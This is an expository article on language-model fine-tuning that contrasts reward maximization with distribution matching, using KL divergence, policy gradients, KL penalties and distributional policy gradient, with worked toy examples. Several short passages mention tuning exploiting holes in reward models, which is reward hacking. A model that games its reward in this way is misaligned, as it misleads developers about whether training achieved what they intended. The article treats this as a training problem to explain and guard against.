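# Distribution Matching and Reward Maximization as Accounts of Language Model Fine-Tuning

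## Language models as probability distributions, and what tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training that follows a language model's initial training on a large body of text. It turns a model that will continue any text into one that answers questions, writes working code or keeps a civil tone. In much of this training, the model produces an answer, another program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers describe the aim of such training in two ways. The first is reward maximization, which means achieving the highest average score. The second is distribution matching, in which somebody specifies how probable each possible answer should be, and training then brings the model's own probabilities as close as it can to that target distribution. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) compares the two as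 approaches to tuning a model with a scoring function.

### The probability of a whole text

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines this exactly. The model assigns a probability to every complete finite string of symbols from a finite set, and these probabilities sum to one. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's work of 1948.

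In current models the symbols are tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, a fully documented family of open models, use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest model. That allows roughly 10^540 different texts of only a hundred tokens, so no computer could store a list of texts with a probability beside each. The model instead takes any beginning of a text and computes the probability of every possible next token. The probability of the whole text is then a product:

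a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · … · a(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}) · a(end | x₁ … x_T)

Here x is a text of T tokens, the upright bar means "given", and "end" is a special symbol that closes the text. The last factor is the probability that the text stops after those T tokens. Suppose that after some question the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, then a full stop 0.8, then the end symbol 0.9. The chance that the reply begins with "Yes." is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The chance that the whole reply is "Yes." is 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the other 0.04 is the chance of a longer reply that begins the same way.

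People almost always give a language model a prompt, and the probability of each reply depends on it. The formulas are easier to read without the prompt, so a(x) can stand for the probability of reply x to some fixed prompt.

To generate a reply, a computer draws the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, computes the next set of probabilities and draws again, until it draws the end symbol. This is plain sampling, and it produces each complete reply x with probability a(x). *Large Language Models*, a primer for mathematicians by Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), also describes other sampling settings. A low "temperature" shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens, and as the temperature approaches zero, the computer takes the likeliest token each time. Even this may not produce the likeliest complete text, because a likely first token can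 have only unlikely continuations. The same weights can therefore yield different distributions under different sampling settings. The theory uses the distribution from plain sampling.

An expectation is an average over all texts, weighted by their probability under the model. Expected reward is one example. Nobody can go through all texts, so researchers estimate an expectation by drawing a batch of replies from the model, scoring each one and taking the mean.

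### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its next-token probabilities, to raise the probability of the text in a huge corpus. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has about 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, much of it synthetic. The K2 Team followed this with what they call mid-training, which used the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work.

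Post-training follows pretraining and includes fine-tuning in the sense used here, which takes two forms. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data, so the optimizer now raises the probability of example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers during training, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Baptista and colleagues point out that supervised training needs only a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning needs fresh samples from the model at each step, drawn from a distribution that changes during training.

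Developers combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in different orders. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) presents as standard a recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning and ends with reinforcement learning. The K2 Team roughly reversed this order for their largest model. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate version for each of five domains, merged the five sets of weights, and finished with supervised fine-tuning to repair the remaining gaps. Companies with closed models disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions only pretraining followed by substantial post-training and fine-tuning, intended to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the company's written constitution.

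Because the order varies, "base model" here means the model from which the tuning under discussion starts, which may already have gone through supervised fine-tuning. a(x) is the probability that the base model assigns to x, and π(x) is the probability that the tuned model assigns to x. Reinforcement learning papers call the tuned model a policy because the field usually studies agents that choose actions.

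Tuning changes a model's parameters, and through them the probabilities of whole texts. The function that produces next-token probabilities never returns exactly zero, so in theory every text already has some probability under the base model, even if that probability is far too small for the text ever to appear in a sample. Tuning therefore does not have to make new texts possible. It moves probability from some texts to others, and the total stays at one.

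### Where the rewards come from

A reward is a number r(x) that scores a single output. Most rewards come from one of two sources.

The first source is a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgments. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from a public dataset: asked for the name of South Africa's president, one model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date, and the label records a preference for the second. To build a reward model, engineers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer, put in a layer that returns one number, and fit the result to many such labels. The usual fit assumes that a person prefers reply x to reply y with probability

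σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two replies with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1.2 means that people choose the higher-scoring reply about 77% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 means about 55%. Adding ten to every reward would not change the predicted preferences, because they depend only on the gaps. A gap measures how reliably people pick one reply over another, which is not quite the same as how much better the reply is. The labels are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

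The second source is a verifier, a program that marks an answer right or wrong. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, write it as a function with just two values, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Theirs relies on Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal mathematical proofs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends verifiers wherever the task permits one. A program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and flattery has no effect on it, whereas a reward model is an approximation with holes that tuning can find. The catch is that the task must be checkable. A program can run a piece of code against its tests, but no program of this kind can decide whether a letter of condolence is tactful. (And a test suite certifies only what its tests cover.)

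A verifier also draws no distinctions among correct answers. A clumsy proof and an elegant one both get 1.

### Four replies

As a running example, suppose that a prompt has only four possible replies, A, B, C and D. The base model gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and their rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1.2. A could be a common wrong answer and the other three correct answers, with D the rarest and slightly the best. A verifier would score B, C and D alike, so the extra 0.2 for D must come from another source, such as a reward model.

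The base model's expected reward is 0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.404. Tuning can raise this by changing the four probabilities. What should they be?

### A measure of difference between distributions

Any answer will move the model away from where it started, and it helps to have a way of measuring how far. The standard measure in this literature is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same texts,

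KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all texts x and the logarithm is the natural one. In words: draw texts from p, note for each how much higher its log probability is under p than under q, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the toy example, a is the base model, and we can compare it with a distribution u that gives each of the four replies a probability of 0.25. Averaging over the base model's replies gives KL(a||u) ≈ 0.44, while averaging over u's replies gives KL(u||a) ≈ 0.65. The second figure is larger because u produces D a quarter of the time and the base model gives D a probability of only 0.02, so D weighs heavily in the average. If q gives zero probability to some text that p can produce,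 KL(p||q) is infinite, while KL(q||p) may still be modest.

For a target distribution p and a tuned model π, the reverse KL is KL(π||p), which takes the average over the tuned model's outputs. The forward KL is KL(p||π), which takes the average over the target's outputs.

Pretraining is a case of distribution matching, whatever one decides about fine-tuning. Baptista and colleagues show that maximizing the average log probability of corpus text is equivalent to minimizing KL(data||model), because the divergence equals the negative of that average plus a constant that does not depend on the model's parameters. This is a forward KL whose target is the distribution of human text and, more recently, synthetic text. Nobody can write that target down as a formula, but the optimizer needs only samples from it, which the corpus supplies.

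### Two answers

In the four-reply example, one way to tune the model is to put all the probability on D. This maximizes expected reward, which is the sum of π(x) r(x) over the replies, because moving probability from any other reply to D increases the sum. Moving 0.01 from B to D adds only 0.002, but each further 0.01 adds the same amount until B has no probability left. With all the probability on D, the tuned model gives that reply every time, for an expected reward of 1.2.

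The other answer is to remove A and leave the remaining replies in their old proportions. B, C and D had 0.40 between them, so dividing each probability by 0.40 gives the filtered distribution of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Kruszewski and colleagues adopt it as their target because, of all the distributions that never give an incorrect answer, it is the closest to the base model, as measured by the KL divergence of the new distribution from the base.

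| | Base model | All mass on D | Filtered distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C (reward 1) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.20 |
| D (reward 1.2) | 0.02 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Expected reward | 0.404 | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 3.91 | 0.92 |

The filtered distribution has an expected reward 0.19 lower but stays much nearer to the base model. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on what the rewards measure. If D's extra 0.2 comes from a reward model fitted to comparisons, it represents a 55-to-45 preference for D, and few people would want to lose B and C altogether for that. If it comes from a measurement that everyone trusts, such as the running time of a correct program, a model that produces B three times out of four looks wasteful.

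These are the simplest versions of the two accounts. Many developers who maximize reward also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model drifts from the base model, and this complicates the first answer considerably. The matching account allows targets other than the filtered distribution, such as one in which D gets more than its old share, but it does require someone to state all four probabilities and judge the tuned model by how closely it reproduces them. Korbak and colleagues describe the underlying disagreement as one between two conceptions of a language model, as a policy that should choose the best action or as a generative model that should capture a varied range of samples. Losing B and C doesn't matter if the model is a policy, but it is damage if the model is a generative model.

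Reward maximization and distribution matching both describe the aim of a training procedure, and a separate argument is needed to conclude anything about what the tuned model is trying to do. Someone who thinks of tuning as reward maximization will easily go on to say that the model is trying to get reward, and may then expect it to look for strange ways of getting more. Someone who thinks of tuning as distribution matching is more likely to say that the model produces replies in certain proportions and is not trying to maximize anything.

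## The view that tuning maximizes a reward

For people who think of tuning as reward maximization, the reward states what the developer wants, and the rest of the training procedure is there to get more of it. The objective is the expected reward,

J(π) = E_{x∼π}[r(x)] = Σ π(x) r(x),

where the subscript means that the replies come from the tuned model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write the goal this way and judge a tuned model by a single number, the gap between its expected reward and the highest that any distribution could reach. A model that gives the same excellent reply every time has a gap of zero.

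The base model matters here as a source of good replies. Huang and colleagues measure its quality by the average number of replies one must draw to get an optimal one. In the four-reply example that number is 50, because the base model gives D a probability of 0.02. One could get D without tuning by drawing 200 replies, scoring them all and keeping the best, which would be D about 98% of the time. On this view, B and C are just worse replies that turn up during the search. Tuning does this search once, during training, so that the user gets D on the first attempt.

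### The policy gradient

A training algorithm needs to know how a small change in the model's parameters would change J. The reward itself offers no help, since a proof checker returns 0 or 1 and has no derivative with respect to anything in the model. But the parameters affect J only through the probabilities, and that turns out to be enough. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters:

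∇J = ∇ Σ π(x) r(x)

= Σ r(x) ∇π(x), because r(x) does not depend on the parameters

= Σ π(x) r(x) ∇ log π(x), because ∇ log π(x) = ∇π(x) / π(x)

= E_{x∼π}[r(x) ∇ log π(x)].

The last line is an average over the model's own replies, so a batch of samples can estimate it. For each sampled reply, the algorithm computes the parameter change that would make that reply more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages over the batch. This is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992 and underlies most later methods.

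Algorithms normally subtract a baseline b from the reward. That leaves the average unchanged, because Σ π(x) ∇ log π(x) is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always one. It does make the estimate less noisy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models, draws a group of replies to each prompt and uses the group's mean reward as b. (Kruszewski and colleagues note that this biases the estimate, because each reply's own reward enters the mean.)

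Suppose each reply in the running example has its own adjustable score, and the probabilities are the exponentials of the scores, rescaled to sum to one. The gradient for each score is then π(x)(r(x) − J). At the start J is 0.404, and the gradients are −0.242 for A, 0.179 for B, 0.048 for C and 0.016 for D. D has the highest reward, but B's gradient is eleven times as large because the model produces B fifteen times as often. If the algorithm follows the gradient in small steps, D's probability rises from 0.020 to about 0.023, then falls to about 0.016 as B crowds it out, while expected reward climbs past 0.9.

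Huang and colleagues call the severe form of this "coverage collapse". They construct a case in which the base model gives an optimal reply at least one time in six, and prove that REINFORCE can drive the probability of that reply to almost nothing while expected reward keeps rising. Recovery then takes a number of steps that grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the collapse. For a reward maximizer, this is a reason to look for a better algorithm while keeping the same aim.

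### Where the maximum lies

In the running example, the expected reward J is highest when all the probability is on D. J is a weighted average of rewards, so it equals the largest reward only if all the probability is on replies that earn that reward. When one reply is best, that reply must therefore have all the probability. A real language model can approach this maximum but never reach it.

Korbak and colleagues consider this a flaw in the objective itself. It would remain even if the algorithm explored all texts evenly and the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

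*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers the case of a verifier, which would give B, C and D the same score of 1. A model that always gives B then earns a reward of 1, as does the filtered distribution and every other mixture of correct replies. So with a verifier, reward maximization neither requires the model to narrow to one reply nor prevents it from doing so.

### The KL penalty

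Tuning from human feedback has usually relied on an amended objective:

J_β(π) = E_{x∼π}[r(x)] − β KL(π||a).

The coefficient β sets the price, in units of reward, of moving away from the base model. At β = 0.1, putting all the mass on D scores 1.2 − 0.1 × 3.91 = 0.81, and the filtered distribution scores 1.01 − 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.92, so the filtered distribution wins. At β = 0.05 the order reverses, with 1.00 for D and 0.96 for the filtered distribution. (Neither is the best available at those settings.)

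The KL penalty came to sequence models from control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks to write melodies and strings that describe molecules. For melodies, rules of music theory supplied the reward, and a frozen copy of the pretrained network supplied the reference. One variant added the frozen copy's log probability to the reward, but this still leaves a single best next note at every point. The full KL penalty also includes a term that rewards the tuned network for spreading its probability. Jaques and colleagues used the penalty because hand-written rewards often can't be trusted, because they wanted to retain what the network had learned from data, and because they thought diverse samples were critical in text, music and molecule design.

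Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human choices. They folded it into the reward,

R(x) = r(x) − β log( π(x) / a(x) ),

which has the same expectation as the objective above. In some runs a controller raised β when the divergence exceeded a chosen value and lowered it when the divergence fell short. With 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the task was to sound positive, and 86% when it was to be vividly descriptive.

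Ziegler and colleagues also wrote that the penalty encourages varied output and keeps the model within the range where the reward model is valid. In the two style tasks, they called it "an important part of the task definition", because the labelers judged style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and relevant.

### The penalty as an aid to optimization

Proponents of the reward view justify the penalty mainly by the reward model's limited range. A reward model learns from replies that resemble the base model's. Its scores for very different replies are guesses, and an optimizer will find the guesses that are too high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, adds that the penalty acts as a trust region, a limit on how far the model may move before the information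 behind each update becomes unreliable. On either account, a developer with a perfect reward and a perfect optimizer would not need the penalty.

*What Broke & Why* describes the failure the penalty is meant to prevent. Reward rises steadily, so the run looks successful, but divergence from the base model keeps climbing, and held-out test scores fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends a β of at least 0.001.

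If the penalty is only an aid, the reference should not have to be the base model, and some recent work replaces the reference during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the penalty during tuning. One periodically resets the reference to the latest version of the model, and the other keeps the original reference and lowers β on a schedule. If every round reached its optimum, the two would produce the same models. In practice the resets did better, and the paper's explanation is that they keep the model near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

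Huang and colleagues give a theoretical version in which each round maximizes reward minus a strong KL penalty, and the resulting model becomes the next round's reference. The exact solution to one round multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales. With β = 1 in the running example, the first round raises D's probability only from 0.02 to 0.04, but after 38 rounds it exceeds 99%, without falling in any round. Repeated rounds with a strong penalty thus lead to the same result that plain reward maximization aims at, and do so more safely. The full guarantees assume a simplified model with fixed features and a reward that is linear in those features, so the results explain why resets might help a real language model but don't prove that they will.

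*What Broke & Why* advises keeping the base model as the reference in most runs, and tightening β or stopping earlier instead of resetting it, because each reset weakens the anchor to the base model's abilities. This argument is about protecting abilities, which a sufficiently broad reward could in principle measure directly. The style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues are harder to reconcile with reward maximization. In the experiment as they ran it, the reward alone did not describe what they wanted, although one can argue that the labelers should have scored coherence too and that the penalty filled a gap in the reward.

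### If diversity matters, reward it

Defenders of reward maximization reject Korbak and colleagues' claim that nobody would want a language model to produce only one reply, even if that reply is truly the best. They argue that if diversity is valuable, the objective should include it, and that staying close to the distribution of web text is a roundabout way to get it. Someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem could reward the model for solving it when its earlier attempts have failed. For an agent that acts in the world, the best action may be all that anyone wants. Although a forecaster should spread probability over tomorrow's possible weather, a program that has found the shortest path through a maze gains nothing by sometimes taking a longer one.

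A reward r(x) scores one output at a time, and J is a weighted average of those scores, so no choice of r(x) can make a varied model strictly better than one that always gives the top reply. Rewarding diversity requires scoring several outputs together. Suppose a model answers twice, independently, and earns a point for each different correct reply. A model that always answers D earns 1 point. The filtered distribution earns about 1.40 on average, and an even split among B, C and D earns about 1.67. The filtered distribution, which keeps the base model's proportions, therefore beats a single reply, but someone who values variety for its own sake would choose the even split.

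Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in translation or summarization. They answer that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that drawing many answers and comparing them often works better than taking the most likely one. Another answer is that people may never be able to write down a reward that covers everything they care about, in which case the base model's tendencies are a useful check on the reward. This last argument seems right for open-ended conversation, but it is much weaker when a proof checker gives the score.

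### What current training recipes do

Many developers have recently removed the KL penalty, which bears on the dispute. Dymetman cites work from 2025 that calls the penalty needlessly conservative for models that reason at length. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, code and tool use, with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. The stated reason for omitting it is "to accelerate RL improvement".

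Lambert's group tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. According to Lambert's lecture on post-training, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has no penalty (β = 0). *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, drops the penalty because the base model and the tuned model would not both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

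Other recipes keep the penalty. *SciLENS* (2026), which trains agents to find and combine scientific evidence, uses IcePop, as *GLM-5* does, but leaves the penalty in. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for designing catalysts, penalizes divergence from the supervised model to prevent degraded language, format drift and outputs that exploit the reward. According to Lambert, the open-source training library open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05, though at least one of its public runs, with a verifier, set β to zero and still trained well.

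A growing number of recipes instead limit drift from the sampling model, the copy that generated the current batch of replies. The model in training moves away from this copy when several updates reuse one batch. The two can also disagree when their weights are identical, because the generation software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities. *GLM-5* discards the training signal from any token for which the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, describes a similar cutoff and a penalty on the squared log ratio between the current model and the previous one. *ReNCE* (2026) uses a KL penalty against the previous model when training a much smaller model on mathematics.

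Lambert attributes the change to tool use. In TMax, training was stable in conversations with fewer than five model turns and grew more unstable past ten, so drift from the sampling model was a more urgent problem than distance from the base model. Limiting that drift can be essential. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch using GRPO with a KL penalty against the sampling model. When the penalty was removed under sparse rewards, the error rate rose during training.

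These limits restrict each step but don't tie the finished model to the base model, because the reference moves along with the model. They fit well with the idea of an optimization aid. Developers also began to drop the base-model penalty as verifiers replaced reward models, which fits the same idea because, as Lambert notes, verifiers are much harder to over-optimize. If the penalty had been meant to preserve the base model's distribution, a more reliable reward would have been no reason to remove it.

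A zero penalty also favors the reward view for a mathematical reason. For any positive β, maximizing J_β is equivalent to minimizing a divergence from a particular target distribution, so either description fits the same training. The formula for that target divides the reward by β, so it is undefined at β = 0. The objective is then just expected reward, and the base model serves only as the starting point. Training still stops long before the model produces only a single reply, and Lambert cites evidence that models which learn from their own samples tend to settle on solutions near the base model even without a penalty. But the training process, not the objective, keeps them close.

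## The view that tuning should match a stated target distribution

Some requirements for a language model apply to its output as a whole. A model may write a good biography every time and still write about women only 7% of the time. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presents a tuning method for such cases, called generation with distributional control. The developer states what the outputs should be like, a formula turns those requirements into a target distribution, and a training algorithm brings the model close to the target. The target's definition includes closeness to the base model, so a developer cannot simply drop that requirement the way many have dropped the KL penalty.

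### Requirements on each text and on proportions

The developer first chooses some features. A feature φ(x) is a number computed from a single text, usually 1 if the text has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The developer then states the average each feature should have over the model's outputs. In an example from Khalifa and colleagues, the average should be 1 for "is about sports" and 0.5 for "mentions a female character".

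If a feature is 1 for texts about sports and 0 for all others, its average can be 1 only if every text is about sports. Requiring that average is therefore a pointwise constraint, which each text either passes or fails. The requirement that half the texts mention a woman is a distributional constraint, because no single text can satisfy or violate it.

A pointwise constraint converts easily into a reward, because φ(x) can serve as the reward itself, but *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a distributional constraint does not. If texts about women receive a higher reward than texts about men, expected reward is highest when every text is about a woman. If they receive a lower reward, it is highest when none is. If the rewards are equal, every proportion gives the same expected reward,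 so 50% is no better than 7%. A more elaborate reward on single outputs doesn't help, for the same reason that no such reward can favor a varied model. A developer could instead score whole batches, or add a KL penalty and adjust the reward until the proportion came out right, but the second approach still requires finding the reward that produces 50%.

### The nearest distribution that meets the requirements

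The requirements alone leave too much open, since a model that alternated between two sentences about sports, only one of which mentioned a woman, would satisfy both. Khalifa and colleagues therefore define the target as the distribution that meets the requirements with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, KL(p||a). They reason that open-ended writing has no reference answers, so the base model is the only standard of fluent text. If the base model gave every text the same probability, this rule would reduce to the maximum entropy principle that E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, which picks the least specific distribution with the required averages.

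For one feature with a required average m, the target has the form

p(x) = a(x) exp(λφ(x)) / Z,

where λ is a number that depends on m, and Z is the partition function, the sum of a(x) exp(λφ(x)) over all texts. To check that no other distribution is closer, let s be any distribution in which φ also has average m. Then

KL(s||a) = Σ s(x) log( s(x) / p(x) ) + Σ s(x) log( p(x) / a(x) )

= KL(s||p) + Σ s(x) (λφ(x) − log Z)

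= KL(s||p) + λm − log Z.

The last line uses only the fact that φ has mean m under s. Since φ also has mean m under p, we can replace s with p, which gives λm − log Z = KL(p||a). So s is farther from the base model than p is by exactly KL(s||p), which is positive unless s and p are the same.

With several features, λφ(x) becomes the sum Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x), with one λᵢ for each feature. The general theorem comes from Csiszár and Shields's (2004) tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics*. If any distributions meet the requirements, exactly one of them is nearest to the base model, and distributions of the exponential form can approximate it to any accuracy.

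The approximation matters for pointwise constraints, where no finite λ is large enough. If 7.4% of the base model's biographies are about women, λ = 5 raises the share to 92% and λ = 10 to 99.94%, but only an infinite λ gives 100%. There is a simpler way to write the limit. Let b(x) be 1 if x meets all the pointwise constraints and 0 otherwise. The acceptable texts all have the same features, so the exponential factor is the same for each of them and cancels when we divide by the sum. What remains is

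p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z, with Z = Σ a(x) b(x).

This is the filtered distribution, the target that Kruszewski and colleagues later adopted. Z is now the probability that a text from the base model is acceptable. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) show that the filtered distribution's KL divergence from the base model is −log Z. This is because filtering multiplies the probability of every acceptable text by 1/Z, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor.

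In the four-reply example, Z = 0.40, so the filtered distribution (0.75, 0.20 and 0.05) has a KL divergence from the original model of −ln 0.40 = 0.92 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The divergence would be 1.20 nats for a model that always gives B and 1.45 for one that splits evenly among B, C and D. A verifier gives all three models the same score, but under the matching account the target is the filtered distribution, which has the smallest divergence.

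Kim and colleagues see the unchanged proportions as the main advantage of this target. If the base model gives "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" a hundred times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa", and both sentences pass the filter, the ratio in the target is still a hundred to one. A target that changed that ratio could damage what the base model has learned about potatoes. But this advantage depends on how accurate the base model is. The false sentence also keeps some probability in the target, and if the base model gives it the higher probability, a filter that doesn't check facts won't correct the error.

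### From 7.4% to 50%

Now suppose that 7.4% of the base model's biographies are about women and the developer wants 50%. With φ(x) = 1 for a biography of a woman, the exponential form multiplies the weight of each such text by e^λ and leaves the others alone. The new share is

0.074 e^λ / (0.074 e^λ + 0.926).

The share of biographies about women equals one half when 0.074 e^λ = 0.926, so λ = ln(0.926 / 0.074) = 2.53. The probability of each biography of a woman, relative to that of each biography of a man, rises by a factor of about 12.5. The divergence from the base model is 0.65 nats, compared with 2.60 for a target in which every biography is about a woman.

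The target distribution keeps the base model's proportions within each group. If most of the women the base model writes about are actresses, most of the women in the target are too, unless the developer adds a constraint on professions.

With several overlapping features there is usually no such simple formula, so Khalifa and colleagues fit the λs numerically. They draw about 20,000 texts from the base model once, and give each text x_j the weight

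w_j = exp(λ·φ(x_j)),

where λ·φ stands for the sum over features. This weight is the ratio of the unnormalized target to the base model, so the weighted average

Σ w_j φ(x_j) / Σ w_j

estimates the average of φ under the target, without any samples from the target. This is importance sampling. The estimate is a function of λ, and an optimizer can change λ and recompute it as often as needed from the same texts. In the case above, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 1,480 biographies of women. The estimated share is 18% at λ = 1, 37% at λ = 2 and 50% at λ = 2.53. The optimizer minimizes the squared gap between the estimated and required averages, and stops when that falls below 0.01.

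Rare combinations make this step less reliable. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in which only 0.14% of the base model's biographies were about women scientists. A sample of 20,000 would include about 28 such biographies, and a target that requires them to make up half of all biographies would depend heavily on those 28 texts.

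### A target without a sampler

The fit yields a score P(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) for any text x, or a(x) b(x) for a filter. This is an energy-based model, in which the scores define a distribution once we divide them by their sum. We can easily compute how much more probable one text is than another, but the scores give no direct way to sample from the distribution. Generating a text one token at a time requires next-token probabilities, which under the target depend on every possible continuation.

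Kim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a filter that removes every text containing "malaria". Suppose half of the base model's texts begin with mosquitoes and 90% of those go on to mention malaria, while none of the other half do. The filter removes 45% of all texts, and about 9% of the remaining texts begin with mosquitoes. If a program instead blocks the word "malaria" whenever it is about to appear, no text will contain it, but half will still begin with mosquitoes. To match the filtered distribution, the model has to begin with mosquitoes less often, before the word "malaria" could come up.

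Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP (the standard assumption that some problems are much harder to solve than to check), there are base models and filters for which no efficient token-by-token model exactly matches the filtered distribution. In their proof, a base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter checks the solution. A model that matched the filtered distribution exactly would never begin with an unsolvable puzzle, so its probabilities would reveal which puzzles have solutions. The theorem concerns the worst case and leaves open how close a model can come on ordinary text.

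When a filter defines the target distribution, one can always sample from it exactly by drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that fail the filter. But when Kim and colleagues required a 30-token text from Google's Gemma-2B to contain the string "amazing", only one draw in 435 succeeded. Tuning replaces most of this repeated sampling with computation done in advance.

### The distributional policy gradient

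The training algorithm comes from Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. They noted that one could treat P(x) as a reward and maximize its average, but that this would concentrate the model on a few texts. They instead minimized the forward KL, KL(p||π). (Other divergences lead to different models when the match is imperfect.)

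Only log π(x) depends on the model's parameters, so the direction that reduces the divergence is

−∇KL(p||π) = E_{x∼p}[∇ log π(x)].

If samples from p were available, this would be ordinary supervised training on them. They aren't, so the algorithm draws from another distribution q, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference with weights:

E_{x∼p}[∇ log π(x)] = (1/Z) E_{x∼q}[ (P(x) / q(x)) ∇ log π(x) ].

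The factor 1/Z is the same for every text, so it only rescales the step. Khalifa and colleagues call their version KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient.

1. Set both the model π and the proposal q equal to the base model a.
2. Draw a text x from q.
3. Compute the weight P(x)/q(x). It is zero for a text that fails a filter, and large for a text that q produces too seldom compared with the target.
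4. Change the parameters of π by α (P(x)/q(x)) ∇ log π(x), where α is the learning rate. This raises the probability of x in proportion to its weight. In practice the computer handles texts in batches of 2,048.
5. After 20,480 texts, estimate Z as the average of P(x)/q(x), combining it with the estimates from earlier rounds. Then estimate KL(p||π) as −log Z + (1/Z) E_{x∼q}[ (P(x)/q(x)) log( P(x)/π(x) ) ], and KL(p||q) in the same way with q in place of π inside the logarithm.
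6. If π is closer to the target than q is, replace q with a copy of π. Either way, go back to step 2.

The update in step 4 looks like REINFORCE with P(x)/q(x) in place of the reward. When q is the current model π, this weight is P(x)/π(x), a pseudo-reward that changes with every update, so the algorithm does not maximize any fixed reward.

In the four-reply example, suppose the model has stopped giving A but gives B too often, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for B, C and D. A verifier scores all three replies 1, so the expected REINFORCE update is zero. The pseudo-reward for a reply, however, falls as the model produces it more often. It is 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 for B and 1 for both C and D, so training moves probability from B to the other two. Training stops when the probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, because all three pseudo-rewards then equal 0.40, which is Z.

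Parshakova and colleagues first drew every sample from the current model, but training had trouble converging. Holding q fixed until π was clearly better, as judged on held-out data, worked much more reliably. Khalifa and colleagues had no data from their targets, so step 5 estimates the divergence instead. Updating q helps considerably with rare events. About one in ten thousand GPT-2 texts contained the word "Vampire", so most early batches of 2,048 would have had no example to learn from. As q improves, more of its texts contain the required word, and each batch contributes more. Khalifa and colleagues tested three words of different rarity and found that training converged faster when q was updated than when it stayed fixed, with a larger advantage for the rarer words.

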